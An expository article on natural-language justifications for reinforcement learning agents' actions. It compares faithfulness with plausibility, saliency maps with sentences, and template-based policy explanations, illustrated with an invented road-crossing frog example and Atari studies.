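# Textual justifications for the actions of reinforcement learning agents

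## What a textual justification is and what it has to explain

A textual justification is a natural-language statement of why a reinforcement learning agent took an action, or why it did not take another one, for example "I moved right because a car was in front of me." Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, and researchers have applied it to video games, robots, driving and drug recommendation. The trained programs do not produce justifications on their own, so a developer who wants them has to add a procedure that writes them or design the agent to use words in choosing its actions. With either approach, the justification may not match what produced the action.

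### What the agent learns

At each time step, the agent observes a state, the information it has about its surroundings, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The designer decides what earns reward. A road-crossing game, for example, might give points for each crossing and a penalty for each collision. The goal of training is behaviour that collects the most total reward, so an action that earns nothing now can still be the best one.

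The policy is the rule, often a neural network, that the agent uses to pick an action in each state. The Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the total future reward expected if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps later adds 7.29 to the Q-value. An agent with good Q-values can act by taking the action with the highest Q-value.

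A widely used way to obtain these values is Q-learning. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives its update rule:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left( r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right)$$

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and α, the learning rate, is a small number. Each step moves the estimate a little towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action.

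The Q-learning update rule stores only a number. If a car hits the player's character, the update lowers a Q-value but doesn't record that a car was involved. A learned policy therefore contains no ready-made reasons, whereas a programmer who writes "if a car is in front and the right is free, move right" records the reason along with the rule. In a small problem, the Q-values sit in a table with one row per state, and anyone can read a row, but it contains no reason for the action. In a larger problem, a neural network replaces the table, often with raw pixels as its input, and computes the values through a long chain of arithmetic in which no step is labelled "car". Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) note in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that such agents require additional steps before a person can understand them.

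Some actions have no reason in the scene. In *Why?*, Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021) trained agents with a common scheme in which the agent usually takes the action that looks best but, with a small probability, takes a random one. For a random action, the correct answer to "why did you do that?" is that it was chosen at random, even if the scene suggests a convincing reason.

### A frog at the side of a road

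One example will serve throughout, and its numbers are invented. An agent controls a frog that has to cross a road. A car is in front of the frog, another car is to its left, and the space to its right is free. The agent has these Q-values, where "up" means forward, towards the far side:

| Action | Q-value |
|---|---|
| right | 6.0 |
| stay | 2.0 |
| up | 1.5 |

In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) trained a system to put an agent's moves in the arcade game *Frogger* into words. One of its outputs for a move to the right begins "I had cars to the left and in front of me".

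In the table, the Q-value for right is 4.0 higher than for staying and 4.5 higher than for up. The table doesn't show whether up scores badly because of the car, because of something further along the road, or because the agent rarely tried it and the estimate is poor. "I moved right because right had the highest Q-value" is true, but the same reason applies to every non-random move the agent makes.

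### What people ask

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which applies social science research to the subject, defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question and states that every why-question presupposes a fact. The question "Why did you move right?" presupposes that the frog moved right, and the obvious answer is "Because a car was in front of me."

The car in front may explain why the frog did not go up, but it does not explain why the frog did not stay where it was. Someone who expected it to wait would ask "why didn't you stay?", which calls for a contrastive explanation, a reason for taking one action rather than a named alternative. The answer has to mention something else, perhaps the car on the left or the time lost by waiting. The chosen action's value of 6.0 is compared with 1.5 for going up and 2.0 for staying, and there is no reason to expect the same explanation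 to cover both. People also want answers to contrastive questions most, according to a 2009 study by Lim, Dey and Avrahami on which *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019) relies.

A third question is "when do you move right?" The answer is a rule, such as "when a car is in front of me and the right is free". Finding that rule requires examining the policy over many states, and the rule may fail in some of them. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) pairs this question with its reverse, "what do you do when a car is in front?", which gives a condition and requires an action as the answer. The two answers can differ, since a frog might move right only when a car blocks its way but usually wait when one does.

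A user may also ask what the agent will do in a hypothetical situation, such as "what will you do if the car in front drives off?" The answer is a prediction that anyone can check by feeding the altered state to the policy, if they have access to it, so this is the easiest of the questions to answer in a verifiably correct way. A backward-looking version asks what would have happened had something been different. The boundary between "why" and "what if" questions is loose. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023), which deals with driving, treats "Why did you not turn right?" as a what-if question about the vehicle's own actions.

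People also ask follow-up questions. *Understanding Your Agent* (2023) used a language model to explain agents and recorded two main types of question from users. They asked what would happen if an absent feature were present, and they asked for clarification, such as why the agent did not consider feature X. This last question is awkward to answer because it presupposes that the agent ignored X. If a user asks why the frog ignored the car on the left, a helpful-sounding reply may accept that premise even though nobody has checked it.

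### One move or the whole policy, during the choice or after it

A policy summary describes how an agent behaves in general, while a justification explains a single move. A summary for the frog might read: "I go up when the way is clear and step aside when it is not." Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, built a system that did both, describing robots' policies and answering general and targeted questions from the people working with them. Saulières adds explanations of a particular sequence of moves, which fall between the two.

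A summary of an agent's behavior is weak evidence for why it took a particular action. Even if the frog generally steps aside for cars, a nearby car may not be why it stepped aside this time. Summaries leave out detail on purpose, as Milani and colleagues point out, and the missing detail may be what decided this move. A correct explanation of one move is also little help in predicting what the frog will do in the next state, where the cars are in different positions.

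Explanations also differ in when they are produced. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure applied to an agent that is already trained. Other agents are built so that the explanation is part of how they choose, and *TREX* (2026) gives decision trees as an example. If the frog's policy were a small tree, it might first test whether a car is in front, then whether the space to the right is free, and then output "right". The path through the tree would be the reason for the action, and turning it into a sentence would be routine. Some newer agents instead write a passage of text before each action and use it to choose the action.

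Post-hoc methods have the practical advantage of leaving a well-performing agent unchanged, but they describe it from outside. One common approach trains a simpler model to imitate the agent and then interprets that model. Milani and colleagues observe that this still explains only the approximation.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that "inherently interpretable" is a claim to verify, even though built-in explanations look safer. Their example is attention, a mechanism in neural networks that puts weights on parts of the input. Researchers had treated these weights as an explanation of the network's output until later work cast doubt on that interpretation.

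### True, convincing, and still not the cause

Jacovi and Goldberg clarified the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility for language processing, and it applies to agents without change. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what produced the action, and plausible to the degree that it convinces a human reader. It can have either quality without the other.

Two frogs can have identical Q-values in the road scene and both move right for different reasons. The first agent responds to traffic and would move up if the car in front were removed. The second trained on a road that happened to have more gaps on the right, and from this spot it moves right whatever the traffic does. For both, "a car was in front of me" is true of the scene, and an onlooker would accept it from either, but the car caused only the first agent's move. Telling the two agents apart requires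 changing the scene and watching what each does, because the sentence and the original scene are the same for both.

Trained agents do behave like the second frog. In the video game *Pong*, the player moves a paddle to return a ball, and the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports that agents can learn to place their own paddle by the position of the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The justification "I moved up because the ball was coming in high" would be convincing and accurate about the ball, but the agent would have moved up because of the opponent's paddle.

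Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested this by making the opponent stand still whenever the ball travelled towards the agent, without changing how the ball behaved. Five of the six agents fell from scores between 5 and 20 to between −13 and −18, where −21 is the worst possible. The sixth, IMPALA, fell from 9 to 6. Human players, who were poor at the game to begin with, improved slightly, from about −15 to −12.

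The same study includes *Freeway*, a game similar to *Frogger* in which a chicken crosses a ten-lane road. The researchers stopped all the cars, which makes crossing trivial.

| Player | Normal traffic | Cars stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | about 18 | about 36 |
| Four of the agents | 27 to 34 | below 1 |
| PPO agent | 31 | about 8 |
| IMPALA agent | 33 | 35 |

Had the four agents been waiting for cars that were about to hit them, stationary cars should have let them through.

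The *Freeway* result is less conclusive than the *Pong* one. No agent had seen a road full of stationary cars in training, and a network can fail on an unfamiliar picture without having relied on the wrong cue in familiar ones. Blüml and colleagues reply in effect that the changed games are easier, since people do better at them, so a failure points to flawed learning. That shows the agents did not learn the game as people do, but not which cue they used. The *Pong* change is more informative because it breaks only one suspected link, between opponent and ball. IMPALA's good score with stopped cars is not much reason to trust it either, because its performance fell by more than half on 10 of the 15 games in the human comparison.

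Some methods openly do not aim for faithfulness. Ehsan and colleagues generate what they call rationales, which model what a human would say in the same situation, and do not claim that these report how the agent decided. This is legitimate as long as the sentences are clearly labeled as rationales, but it becomes a problem when a reader takes them for reports of the agent's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge believes to be the model's reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome, because the judge would trust it without good reason.

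Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any sentence short enough to read leaves out part of what the network computed, and Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will ever find a strictly faithful explanation. For example, "A car was in front of me" may be partly faithful if the frog's move depended on both cars. How much a justification can leave out depends on what the reader will use it for.

### What a builder has to decide

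Designers first have to choose which question the system will answer. A system that answers only "why?" will disappoint a user who expected the frog to wait. To answer "when?", a system has to sample many states first.

What a developer can explain depends on their access to the agent. With only recordings, they can describe patterns in what the agent did. If they can run the policy on chosen states, they can answer what-if questions, and if they have access to the Q-values, they can compare the actions that the agent passed over. Some methods require decisions before training starts. Milani and colleagues include in this group splitting the reward into named parts so that an explanation can refer to them. Other methods work only with one type of policy.

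The words in a justification can also come from different sources. An engineer can write the phrases by hand, human players can supply explanations for a model to imitate, a language model can compose them, or the agent can generate its own. Even a single word for something in the environment, such as "car", needs a source. Mishra and colleagues assume that every state comes as a list of features that a domain expert understands, and they exclude games played from raw pixels because extracting such features from pixels is an open problem.

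Finally, a justification has to be checked. Asking people whether a sentence is convincing measures its plausibility, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness, because if they understood the model, they would not need the explanation. Tests on the agent itself are indirect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes them as proxies that rest on different assumptions, so their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. They also require access to the agent. A developer who has only recordings of the frog can ask people to rate its sentence, but cannot remove the car and see whether the frog still moves right.

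## What words can say that a saliency map cannot

A saliency map is an image that shows how strongly each region of an agent's input influences its output. Milani and colleagues list saliency maps and natural language as the two most common ways to explain single actions of a policy that people cannot read directly. A saliency map of the frog's road would overlay the picture with bright and dark patches, perhaps brightest on the car in front. The map contains no words, so a developer can produce it without a list of phrases or a collection of human explanations.

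### How to make a map

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, introduced a method that damages the picture a little at a time and records how the network reacts. They used it on agents that play games for the Atari 2600 console from raw pixels. The procedure for one frame is:

1. Pick a point (i, j) in the current frame.
2. Blur a small patch around that point and leave the rest sharp.
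3. Run the network on the altered frame, with all earlier frames unchanged.
4. Measure how far the outputs moved from the outputs for the original frame.
5. Repeat across the picture and colour each point by its result.

The blur in step 2 mixes the frame I with a blurred copy of it, A(I):

$$\Phi(I_t,i,j) = I_t \odot (1 - M(i,j)) + A(I_t) \odot M(i,j)$$

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The mask M(i, j) is highest at the chosen point and fades towards 0 over a few pixels, so the picture is blurred there and untouched further away. Step 4 then gives the point its score:

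$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\| \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \right\|^2$$

Here π_u is the network's raw scores for the actions, before it turns them into probabilities. I₁:ₜ is the sequence of frames up to now, and I′₁:ₜ is the same sequence with its last frame replaced by the blurred one. The formula gives half the sum of the squared changes in the action scores. A second map does the same for the network's estimate of future reward.

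The method only requires running the network on altered pictures, so the network doesn't need retraining. Greydanus and colleagues scored every fifth pixel in each direction, which took 256 extra runs of the network for each frame of 80 by 80 pixels.

The frog's Q-values can stand in for the action scores. Suppose that blurring different parts of the road scene has these effects (the numbers are again invented):

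| Blurred region | right | stay | up | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 6.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | |
| car in front | 6.0 | 2.0 | 7.5 | 18.0 |
| the frog itself | 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 18.0 |
| car on the left | 6.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| bare road on the right | 6.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |

The car in front and the frog are equally bright on the saliency map, but for opposite reasons. Blurring the car makes going up look attractive, so the frog would go up. If the frog is blurred instead, moving right looks worthless and the frog would stay put. The map doesn't show this difference because its formula squares the changes, which removes their direction, and then adds them together, which hides which action changed. The bare road scores zero because a patch of a single colour looks the same after blurring.

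Other maps differ mainly in how they measure influence. A gradient map (also called a Jacobian map) uses calculus to find how much the output would change if each pixel changed very slightly. It takes little computation, but Greydanus and colleagues found such maps hard to read and point out that changing an image along the gradient tends to produce pictures unlike any the game would display.

An object map removes whole objects. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, find each object by comparing the screen with stored pictures of the game's characters, paint it over with the background colour, and subtract:

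$$w = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a)$$

Here s is the original state and s_o is the state with the object painted over. The score can be positive or negative, so an object can count for or against an action. If painting over the car in front has the same effect as blurring it did above, the car scores 1.5 − 7.5 = −6.0 for going up and 6.0 − 6.0 = 0 for moving right. Iyer and colleagues compute the map for the action the agent takes, which here is moving right, so the car would be blank on it even though the frog would have gone up without the car. To see the car's effect, a developer would have to request the map for going up, the rejected action.

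Attention maps display a network's attention weights, so the developer has to build attention into the network before training. Relevance propagation, which Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) use in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, passes the output for one action back through the layers. It divides each unit's share among the units that fed it, so that the pixels' shares add up to the original output. In the road scene, the pixels' shares would add up to the 6.0 for moving right.

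### The same move as a map and as a sentence

On the blur map, the car in front and the frog are bright, the car on the left is faint, and the rest is dark. A detailed explanation of the same move might be, "I moved right instead of going up because a car was in front of me and nothing was on my right, and I'll go up once it has passed."

The phrase "in front of me" describes where the car is relative to the frog. The saliency map highlights both but doesn't show that their relative position matters. An agent that steps aside for any nearby car, whatever its direction, could produce the same two bright patches.

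"Nothing was on my right" is a negation, which the blur map can't show because it can't mark bare road. A gradient map could highlight that patch, but a viewer would still have to guess that it mattered because it was empty.

The phrase "instead of going up" names an action the agent rejected. Saliency maps are poor at showing such alternatives, because the blur map combines all the actions and a signed object map covers only one, so comparing two actions takes two maps. Other kinds of pictures handle this better. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) generate a slightly altered image of the game in which the agent would choose differently. In their example, an agent playing *Pacman* does not take the fastest path to a pill. When the image is altered to remove the ghost, the agent does take that path, which suggests that it had avoided the path because of the ghost.

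A sentence can also state a condition, such as "I step aside whenever a car is in front of me." A saliency map covers only one frame, so a viewer would have to look through many maps and notice what the frames have in common to work out the rule.

A saliency map also doesn't show the purpose of an action. An agent moves away from a bright object "to avoid being hit" and towards one "to catch the fly", but the blur map looks the same in both cases. The sign in an object map partly indicates the purpose, because it separates objects that raise an action's value from objects that lower it. Iyer and colleagues propose, as future work, automatically generating sentences such as "I chose to go right to avoid the ghost" from their maps.

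Time is even harder to show in a saliency map. Greydanus and colleagues blur only the current frame, but their agents also have a memory of earlier ones. In *Pong*, their agent's map was almost dark over the ball as it approached. They attribute this to the ball's predictable movement, which the agent hardly needs to check from frame to frame. A viewer who didn't know about the memory might conclude that the ball didn't matter. In a separate test, they reduced the agent's memory values by 1% at each moment, and the outputs of the *Pong* and *Breakout* agents changed most just before the ball reached the paddle. They call this result preliminary because the agents might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

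### What the sentence loses

A saliency map shows exactly where an influence is, so a bright patch can identify a specific car when the phrase "a car" could mean any car on the road. The map also shows how strong each influence is. The sentence "I had cars to the left and in front of me" treats both cars equally, but in the table above the car in front scores 18.0 and the car on the left scores 0.5. A writer can add "mainly", but including a number for every region would make the sentence unreadable.

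The main advantage of a saliency map is that its numbers come from running the agent's own network. It doesn't require training a second model to describe the agent, or an engineer to decide beforehand what could matter. Greydanus and colleagues criticise Hayes and Shah's work for relying on hand-made features, because these are impractical for agents that learn from pixels.

An experiment of theirs shows why the lack of a vocabulary can help. They added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, whose brightness encoded the move an expert agent would most probably make, and trained agents to copy the expert. They trained control agents the same way, but with random values in those pixels. Both groups scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. The saliency maps showed a clear difference in all three games, with the hint pixels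 bright for the agents that relied on them. A system whose phrases cover only balls, paddles and bricks would have had no words for the hints, and might well have attributed the agents' moves to the ball.

Saliency maps also helped the researchers understand agents that played badly. In *Ms. Pacman*, several partly trained agents responded to the corridors of the maze but not to the ghosts. The researchers then checked the reward and found that the agents received zero, rather than a penalty, when a ghost caught them.

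### Who supplies the meaning

For *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims about agents that used saliency maps as evidence. The claims came from 11 papers in a set of 90. In all 46, researchers interpreted bright areas as what the agent was focusing on. In 40 (87%), they also proposed what the agent had learned or why it acted. They provided additional or more direct experimental evidence for only three claims, none of which was among the 30 based on gradient or attention maps.

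The wording of the claims shows how much observers added to the saliency maps. In 2015, Bogdanovic and colleagues wrote that an agent playing *Freeway*, a game in which a chicken crosses a road, "correctly ignores" a distant line of cars and focuses on "much more dangerous" ones nearby. The map could show only a bright region and a dark one, so "correctly" and "dangerous" came from the observers' own knowledge that cars are a threat to the chicken. In 2018, Yang and colleagues wrote that an agent in a racing game "celebrates in advance" when it is close to its target. Another claim was that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues object that no one could say what observation would prove this false.

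In each case, a researcher looked at a saliency map and wrote a textual justification without checking it. A system that produces such text has to automate this step from bright pixels to a reason.

One of the exceptions, by Annasamy and Sycara, was easy to check. Their maps suggested that a *Ms. Pacman* agent had memorised positions, so they added a pellet beside a path it had followed in training. The agent left it uneaten and continued its trained moves.

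Atrey and colleagues ran three tests using versions of Atari games whose state they could edit. Moving a car this way produces a picture the game could draw, unlike smearing the car.

Atrey and colleagues first examined the tunnel in *Breakout*, a game in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall. Strong agents often open a gap at one side and send the ball through it to bounce along the top. Bright saliency at the gap had encouraged the view that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If they do, a tunnel elsewhere in the wall should also be bright. Atrey and colleagues mirrored the bricks, then the bricks, ball and paddle together, but the bright pattern did not move with the tunnel in either case. When they slid the bricks sideways, saliency at the tunnel decreased in one direction and increased in the other. Saliency therefore depended on the tunnel's position as well as its presence.

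The test is evidence against that agent having a general concept of "tunnel". It doesn't settle how the agent behaves, because it measured saliency and not whether the agent sent the ball towards the displaced gap. An agent could also have learned to aim at a gap in one place.

The second case came from *Amidar*, in which the player covers a network of passages while avoiding enemies. On the saliency map, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's character. The agent may have been using the score to track its place in a memorised route. The researchers froze the displayed score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. Each change affected the agent's reward, typically because the agent died early, but the score's brightness followed almost the same course as in the unaltered game. The score did matter in some way, as its brightness on the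 map suggested. But the map looked much the same whether the agent was coping or failing, so nobody could have told from it how the agent used the score.

In the third case, researchers watching *Amidar* thought that enemies became brighter as they approached the player. They measured distance and object saliency over 1,000 frames, and the correlations for the five enemies varied in sign, from −0.30 to 0.12. When the researchers intervened to move the enemies, the correlations shrank to between −0.06 and 0.04, so the pattern was mostly the researchers' own impression.

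All three cases used one type of agent and two games, and Atrey and colleagues say the choice of agent was arbitrary. They conclude that saliency maps are a tool for exploring and not for explaining. To get a testable claim from a map, they recommend writing it in a fixed form: a set of concepts is salient, which implies that the agent has learned some representation, which results in some behaviour. For the frog, this would be "the car in front is salient, so the agent has learned to recognise a blocked path, which results in stepping aside." A developer can test that sentence by moving the car.

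Researchers have been slow to change their practice. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes saliency maps for agents as primarily an exploratory tool and identifies only two earlier studies that analysed them quantitatively and systematically.

### What maps do for the people who look at them

Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students videos of two of their *Breakout* agents, one that relied on hint pixels and a control, and asked which had the more robust strategy. The students then watched the same videos with saliency maps and answered again.

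| Answer | Video alone | Video with maps |
|---|---|---|
| control agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| agent relying on hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The change amounts to seven students. The paper reports no significance test, and everyone saw the maps second, so a second viewing may have helped a little. But the students generally said they had switched after noticing the agent's focus on "the green dots", which suggests that the maps did help. The task also suited a map unusually well, because the agent's flaw was that it depended on one small region at the edge of the screen, and the students only had to see that the map highlighted it.

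Iyer and colleagues gave 40 participants a harder task, using *Ms. Pacman*. Participants first judged whether a set of object maps belonged to a video clip they had just seen. They were right 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They then watched new clips that stopped before an important move and predicted that move. Half the participants also saw object maps, and the other half saw ordinary screenshots. The map group predicted 58.0% of the moves correctly and the screenshot group 56.5%, which was not a significant difference.

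The average does not show some large differences between clips. In one clip, Pacman could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some pellets. Of the participants shown screenshots, 75% predicted left, and all but one of their explanations mentioned the cherry. Pacman went down, as 60% of the participants shown maps had predicted. The pellets were dark and prominent on those maps. A system trained on human explanations might produce a sentence like "She'll go left to eat the cherry", which was wrong for this agent. The screenshot group did better on another clip. Their screenshots showed the walls and what each object was, which the object maps did not.

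Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, compared saliency maps with bars that split each action's expected reward into named types, such as "enemy fort destroyed". They recruited 124 people, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course, and had them study an agent in a simple strategy game over 14 decisions. One group saw only the game, and the other three also saw the maps, the bars, or both. Afterward, the participants described in writing how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

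The group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with neither (p = 0.005). Participants who saw bars, with or without maps, scored higher than those who did not (p = 0.012). The same comparison for maps was not significant at the 0.05 level (p = 0.086). In their descriptions, 46 people mentioned that the agent was maximising its score, and 36 of them had seen bars. Fifteen noticed that it behaved differently when close to death, and 10 of them had seen maps. That is only slightly more than chance would give, since about half of all participants saw maps.

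The bars are not sentences, but they name what the agent stands to gain or lose. This conveys the agent's purpose, which is one of the things a saliency map leaves out. That may be why the bars helped people's descriptions more than the maps did, but the experiment can't confirm this because bars and maps differ in many other ways.

Participants guessed which object the agent would attack before each decision, and more explanation did not always make their guesses more accurate. At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations was the least accurate and the group with neither was the most accurate. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Some participants tried to account for everything they had been shown, and a few complained of confusion.

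Huber, Weitz and colleagues added saliency maps to video summaries, which are short clips chosen to show an agent's overall behaviour. Their 133 online participants studied three *Pacman* agents trained on different rewards. Half saw clips of typical play, and half saw clips of moments when the choice of action mattered most. Within each half, only some saw the maps over the video. Participants described each agent's strategy, picked the objects most important to it, and chose which of two agents they would like to play on their behalf.

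Choosing better clips made a significant difference but adding maps did not, although there was a trend towards better written descriptions when maps accompanied the well-chosen clips. Huber and colleagues report that most participants never mentioned the maps when justifying their answers. One wrote, "I do not believe that the green highlighting was useful or relevant." Another could not decide whether it was better for an AI to look around the board or to concentrate on a small area.

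That second participant understood the map but was still stuck. Huber and colleagues point out that in image classification, a viewer need only recognise the highlighted object, such as the dog in an image the network labelled "dog". With an agent, the viewer also has to work out how the highlighted region affects a long-term plan. A follow-up, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), dropped the maps and combined the summaries with rewards split into named parts.

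None of these studies gave one group a sentence and another group a saliency map of the same decision, and a limited search found no such comparison from 2025 or 2026. The nearest recent work includes *TalkToAgent* (2025), which supplies textual interpretations along with visualisations but does not compare the two. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a randomised trial with 70 participants that compares its explanations with no explanation. People may understand agents better through text than through saliency maps, but the evidence for this is indirect.

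### Richer in meaning, no closer to the cause

People often recommend text over saliency maps because it is semantically richer, and text can indeed express more. An ordinary sentence can describe relations, conditions, absences, rejected actions, purposes and plans, most of which a saliency map cannot mark. The survey by Atrey and colleagues supports this indirectly, since researchers who had maps still felt the need to write sentences.

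A sentence can express more than a saliency map, but it is not necessarily faithful to how the agent chose its action, and each added claim could be wrong. "I moved right because a car was in front of me" makes one causal claim. Adding "instead of going up", "to avoid being hit" and "and I'll go up once it has passed" makes three more claims, each of which could sound natural but be false of this agent.

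A saliency map is a much weaker claim than a textual justification. A score of 18.0 on the car means that blurring the car changed the outputs by that amount, which is true by construction. Readers go wrong when they treat the score as the agent's reason for acting.

Blurring the car might distinguish the two frogs from the previous section, one that responds to traffic and one that always moves right from this spot. If the outputs of the frog that always moves right don't change, its map is dark over the car, which gives us reason to doubt the explanation "a car was in front of me." But the formula measures changes in the outputs, and these don't always change the frog's choice. Suppose that blurring the car raises that frog's value for going up from 1.5 to 5.5. The car then scores 8.0 and looks bright, but the frog still moves right because 5.5 is below the value of 6.0 for moving right.

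A developer who has both a saliency map and a textual justification can check the text against the map. If the text mentions a car but the map is dark where the car is, the text may be wrong, or the agent may be relying on its memory of earlier frames. If the text doesn't mention a bright region, as with the hint pixels, the system may lack the words for what the agent is using. Either way, the next step is to change the game and see whether the agent acts differently.

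## Answering questions about a policy with templates

An engineer can write the words of a justification in advance and have a program choose the ones that fit. *Policy Explanation in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues, 2008) does this for an assistant that trains power-plant operators. The assistant recommends an action, such as closing the feed-water valve, and names the variable that matters most in the present state. The program finds that variable by changing one variable at a time, keeping the others fixed, and recording how much the expected future reward changes. It inserts the variable with the largest effect into a template, along with facts about the equipment from a hand-built knowledge base. In a companion paper, *Integrating Probabilistic and Knowledge-Based Systems for Explanation Generation*, the program picked the same variable as a human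 expert in all 10 cases.

The power-plant assistant shows an explanation when a trainee makes an error. Hayes and Shah instead let the user choose the question.

### From annotated code to a sentence

Hayes and Shah designed their system for people who work beside a robot and cannot read its control code, or would learn little from reading it. A developer carries out the first four steps once, and the system runs the last four for every question.

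1. Annotate the code. The developer marks the variables that make up the state and the functions that count as actions. For the frog, these would be the positions of the frog and the cars, and the functions that move the frog.
2. Log some runs. Whenever the agent acts, the system records the action and the state at that moment.
3. Build a graph from the log. Each state is a node, and each action is an arrow to the state that followed, with a record of how often this happened.
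4. Define communicable predicates. A communicable predicate is a yes-or-no test on the state that comes with a phrase for each answer.
5. Match the user's question to a question template, such as "When do you {action}?"
6. Find the states in the graph that bear on the question.
7. Describe those states with as few predicates as possible.
8. Put the phrases into an answer template, such as "I {action} when {description}."

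The log contains only states and actions, so the procedure is the same whether the policy is a hand-written rule, a table of Q-values or a neural network.

Three predicates are enough for the road-crossing example:

| Predicate | Phrase if true | Phrase if false |
|---|---|---|
| F | a car is in front | no car is in front |
| L | a car is to the left | no car is to the left |
| R | the right is free | the right is blocked |

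The three yes-or-no features sort every possible state into one of 2³ = 8 combinations. Anything else about the road, such as the speed of the cars, has no phrase, so it cannot appear in an answer.

### "When do you move right?"

Suppose that, in the log, the frog moves right in two of the eight combinations, (F, L, R) and (F, not-L, R). It stays put when a car is in front and the right is blocked, and it goes up when no car is in front.

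The system treats the states where the frog moved right as targets and all other logged states as non-targets. It needs a description that is true of every target and of no non-target. Listing the two combinations would do, but the answer would be long: "I move right when a car is in front and a car is to the left and the right is free, or when a car is in front and no car is to the left and the right is free." The car on the left makes no difference, so the description can drop it:

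$$(F \land L \land R) \lor (F \land \lnot L \land R) = F \land R$$

Here ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The sentence becomes "I move right when a car is in front and the right is free."

The Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard procedure for simplifying logical formulas, automates this. It represents each target as a row of bits, here 111 and 101, and merges any two rows that differ in exactly one place. The merged row, 1–1, has a dash where the predicate no longer matters. The algorithm repeats this until no more rows can be merged, then picks the smallest set of resulting rows that covers all the targets. For "When do you go up?", the rows 000, 001, 010 and 011 merge in pairs, and the merged pairs combine into 0––, so the answer is "when no car is in front".

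Leaving a predicate out of a template answer implies that the agent's choice did not depend on it. The *Frogger* rationale from Ehsan and colleagues mentions cars to the left and in front, as a human player might. The template answer omits the car on the left because the frog's choice did not depend on that car in the log.

Gaps in the log can make an answer too short. Suppose the log has no state in which a car is in front of the frog and the right is blocked. A minimiser that can treat missing combinations as either matching or not matching will then shorten the answer to "I move right when a car is in front." This fits every logged state, but it will be wrong when the frog meets a car in front and cannot move right.

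### "Why didn't you?" and "What will you do when?"

To answer "Why didn't you move right?", the system compares the present state with the states in which the agent does move right, and reports a difference. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which adapts the method to teams of agents, describes one way to find this difference. The present state is the only target, the states in which the agent takes the expected action are the non-targets, and the same minimiser finds the shortest description that separates them.

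If the frog stays put with a car in front, a car to the left, and the right blocked, its current state is F, L, not-R. The frog moves right in the states F, L, R and F, not-L, R. R is the only predicate that differs between the current state and both of these, so the answer is "I didn't move right because the right was blocked."

This can go wrong when the present state differs in more than one way. Suppose the frog went up when no car was in front, a car was to the left and the right was blocked. Either "no car was in front" or "the right was blocked" separates this state from those where the frog moves right, and both are equally short. If the system picks "the right was blocked", a listener will reasonably expect the frog to move right once the space is free. The frog would still go up because no car is in front, so the explanation is misleading even though the difference it gives is real.

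To answer "What will you do when a car is in front?", the system collects the logged states that satisfy the condition and looks up what the agent did in them, with no need for minimisation. Listing every action would give "I move right or stay." The multi-agent version reports only the most frequent relevant action, which makes a more useful sentence but hides the exceptions. If no logged state satisfies the condition, the developer has to run the policy on such a state to get an answer.

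### Two states that look the same in words

Suppose two states both have a car in front, a car to the left and a free space to the right. In one, the road beyond the free space is empty, and the frog moves right. In the other, a truck is approaching that space, and the frog stays put. F, L and R have the same values in both states, so no formula built from these three predicates can distinguish them. The developer can add a predicate for approaching vehicles or accept a description that is sometimes wrong.

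An invented log of 500 states shows how this plays out:

| Situation | Moved right | Did something else |
|---|---|---|
| F, L, R | 50 | 4 |
| F, not-L, R | 40 | 16 |
| F, not-R | 6 | 120 |
| not-F | 4 | 260 |
| Total | 100 | 400 |

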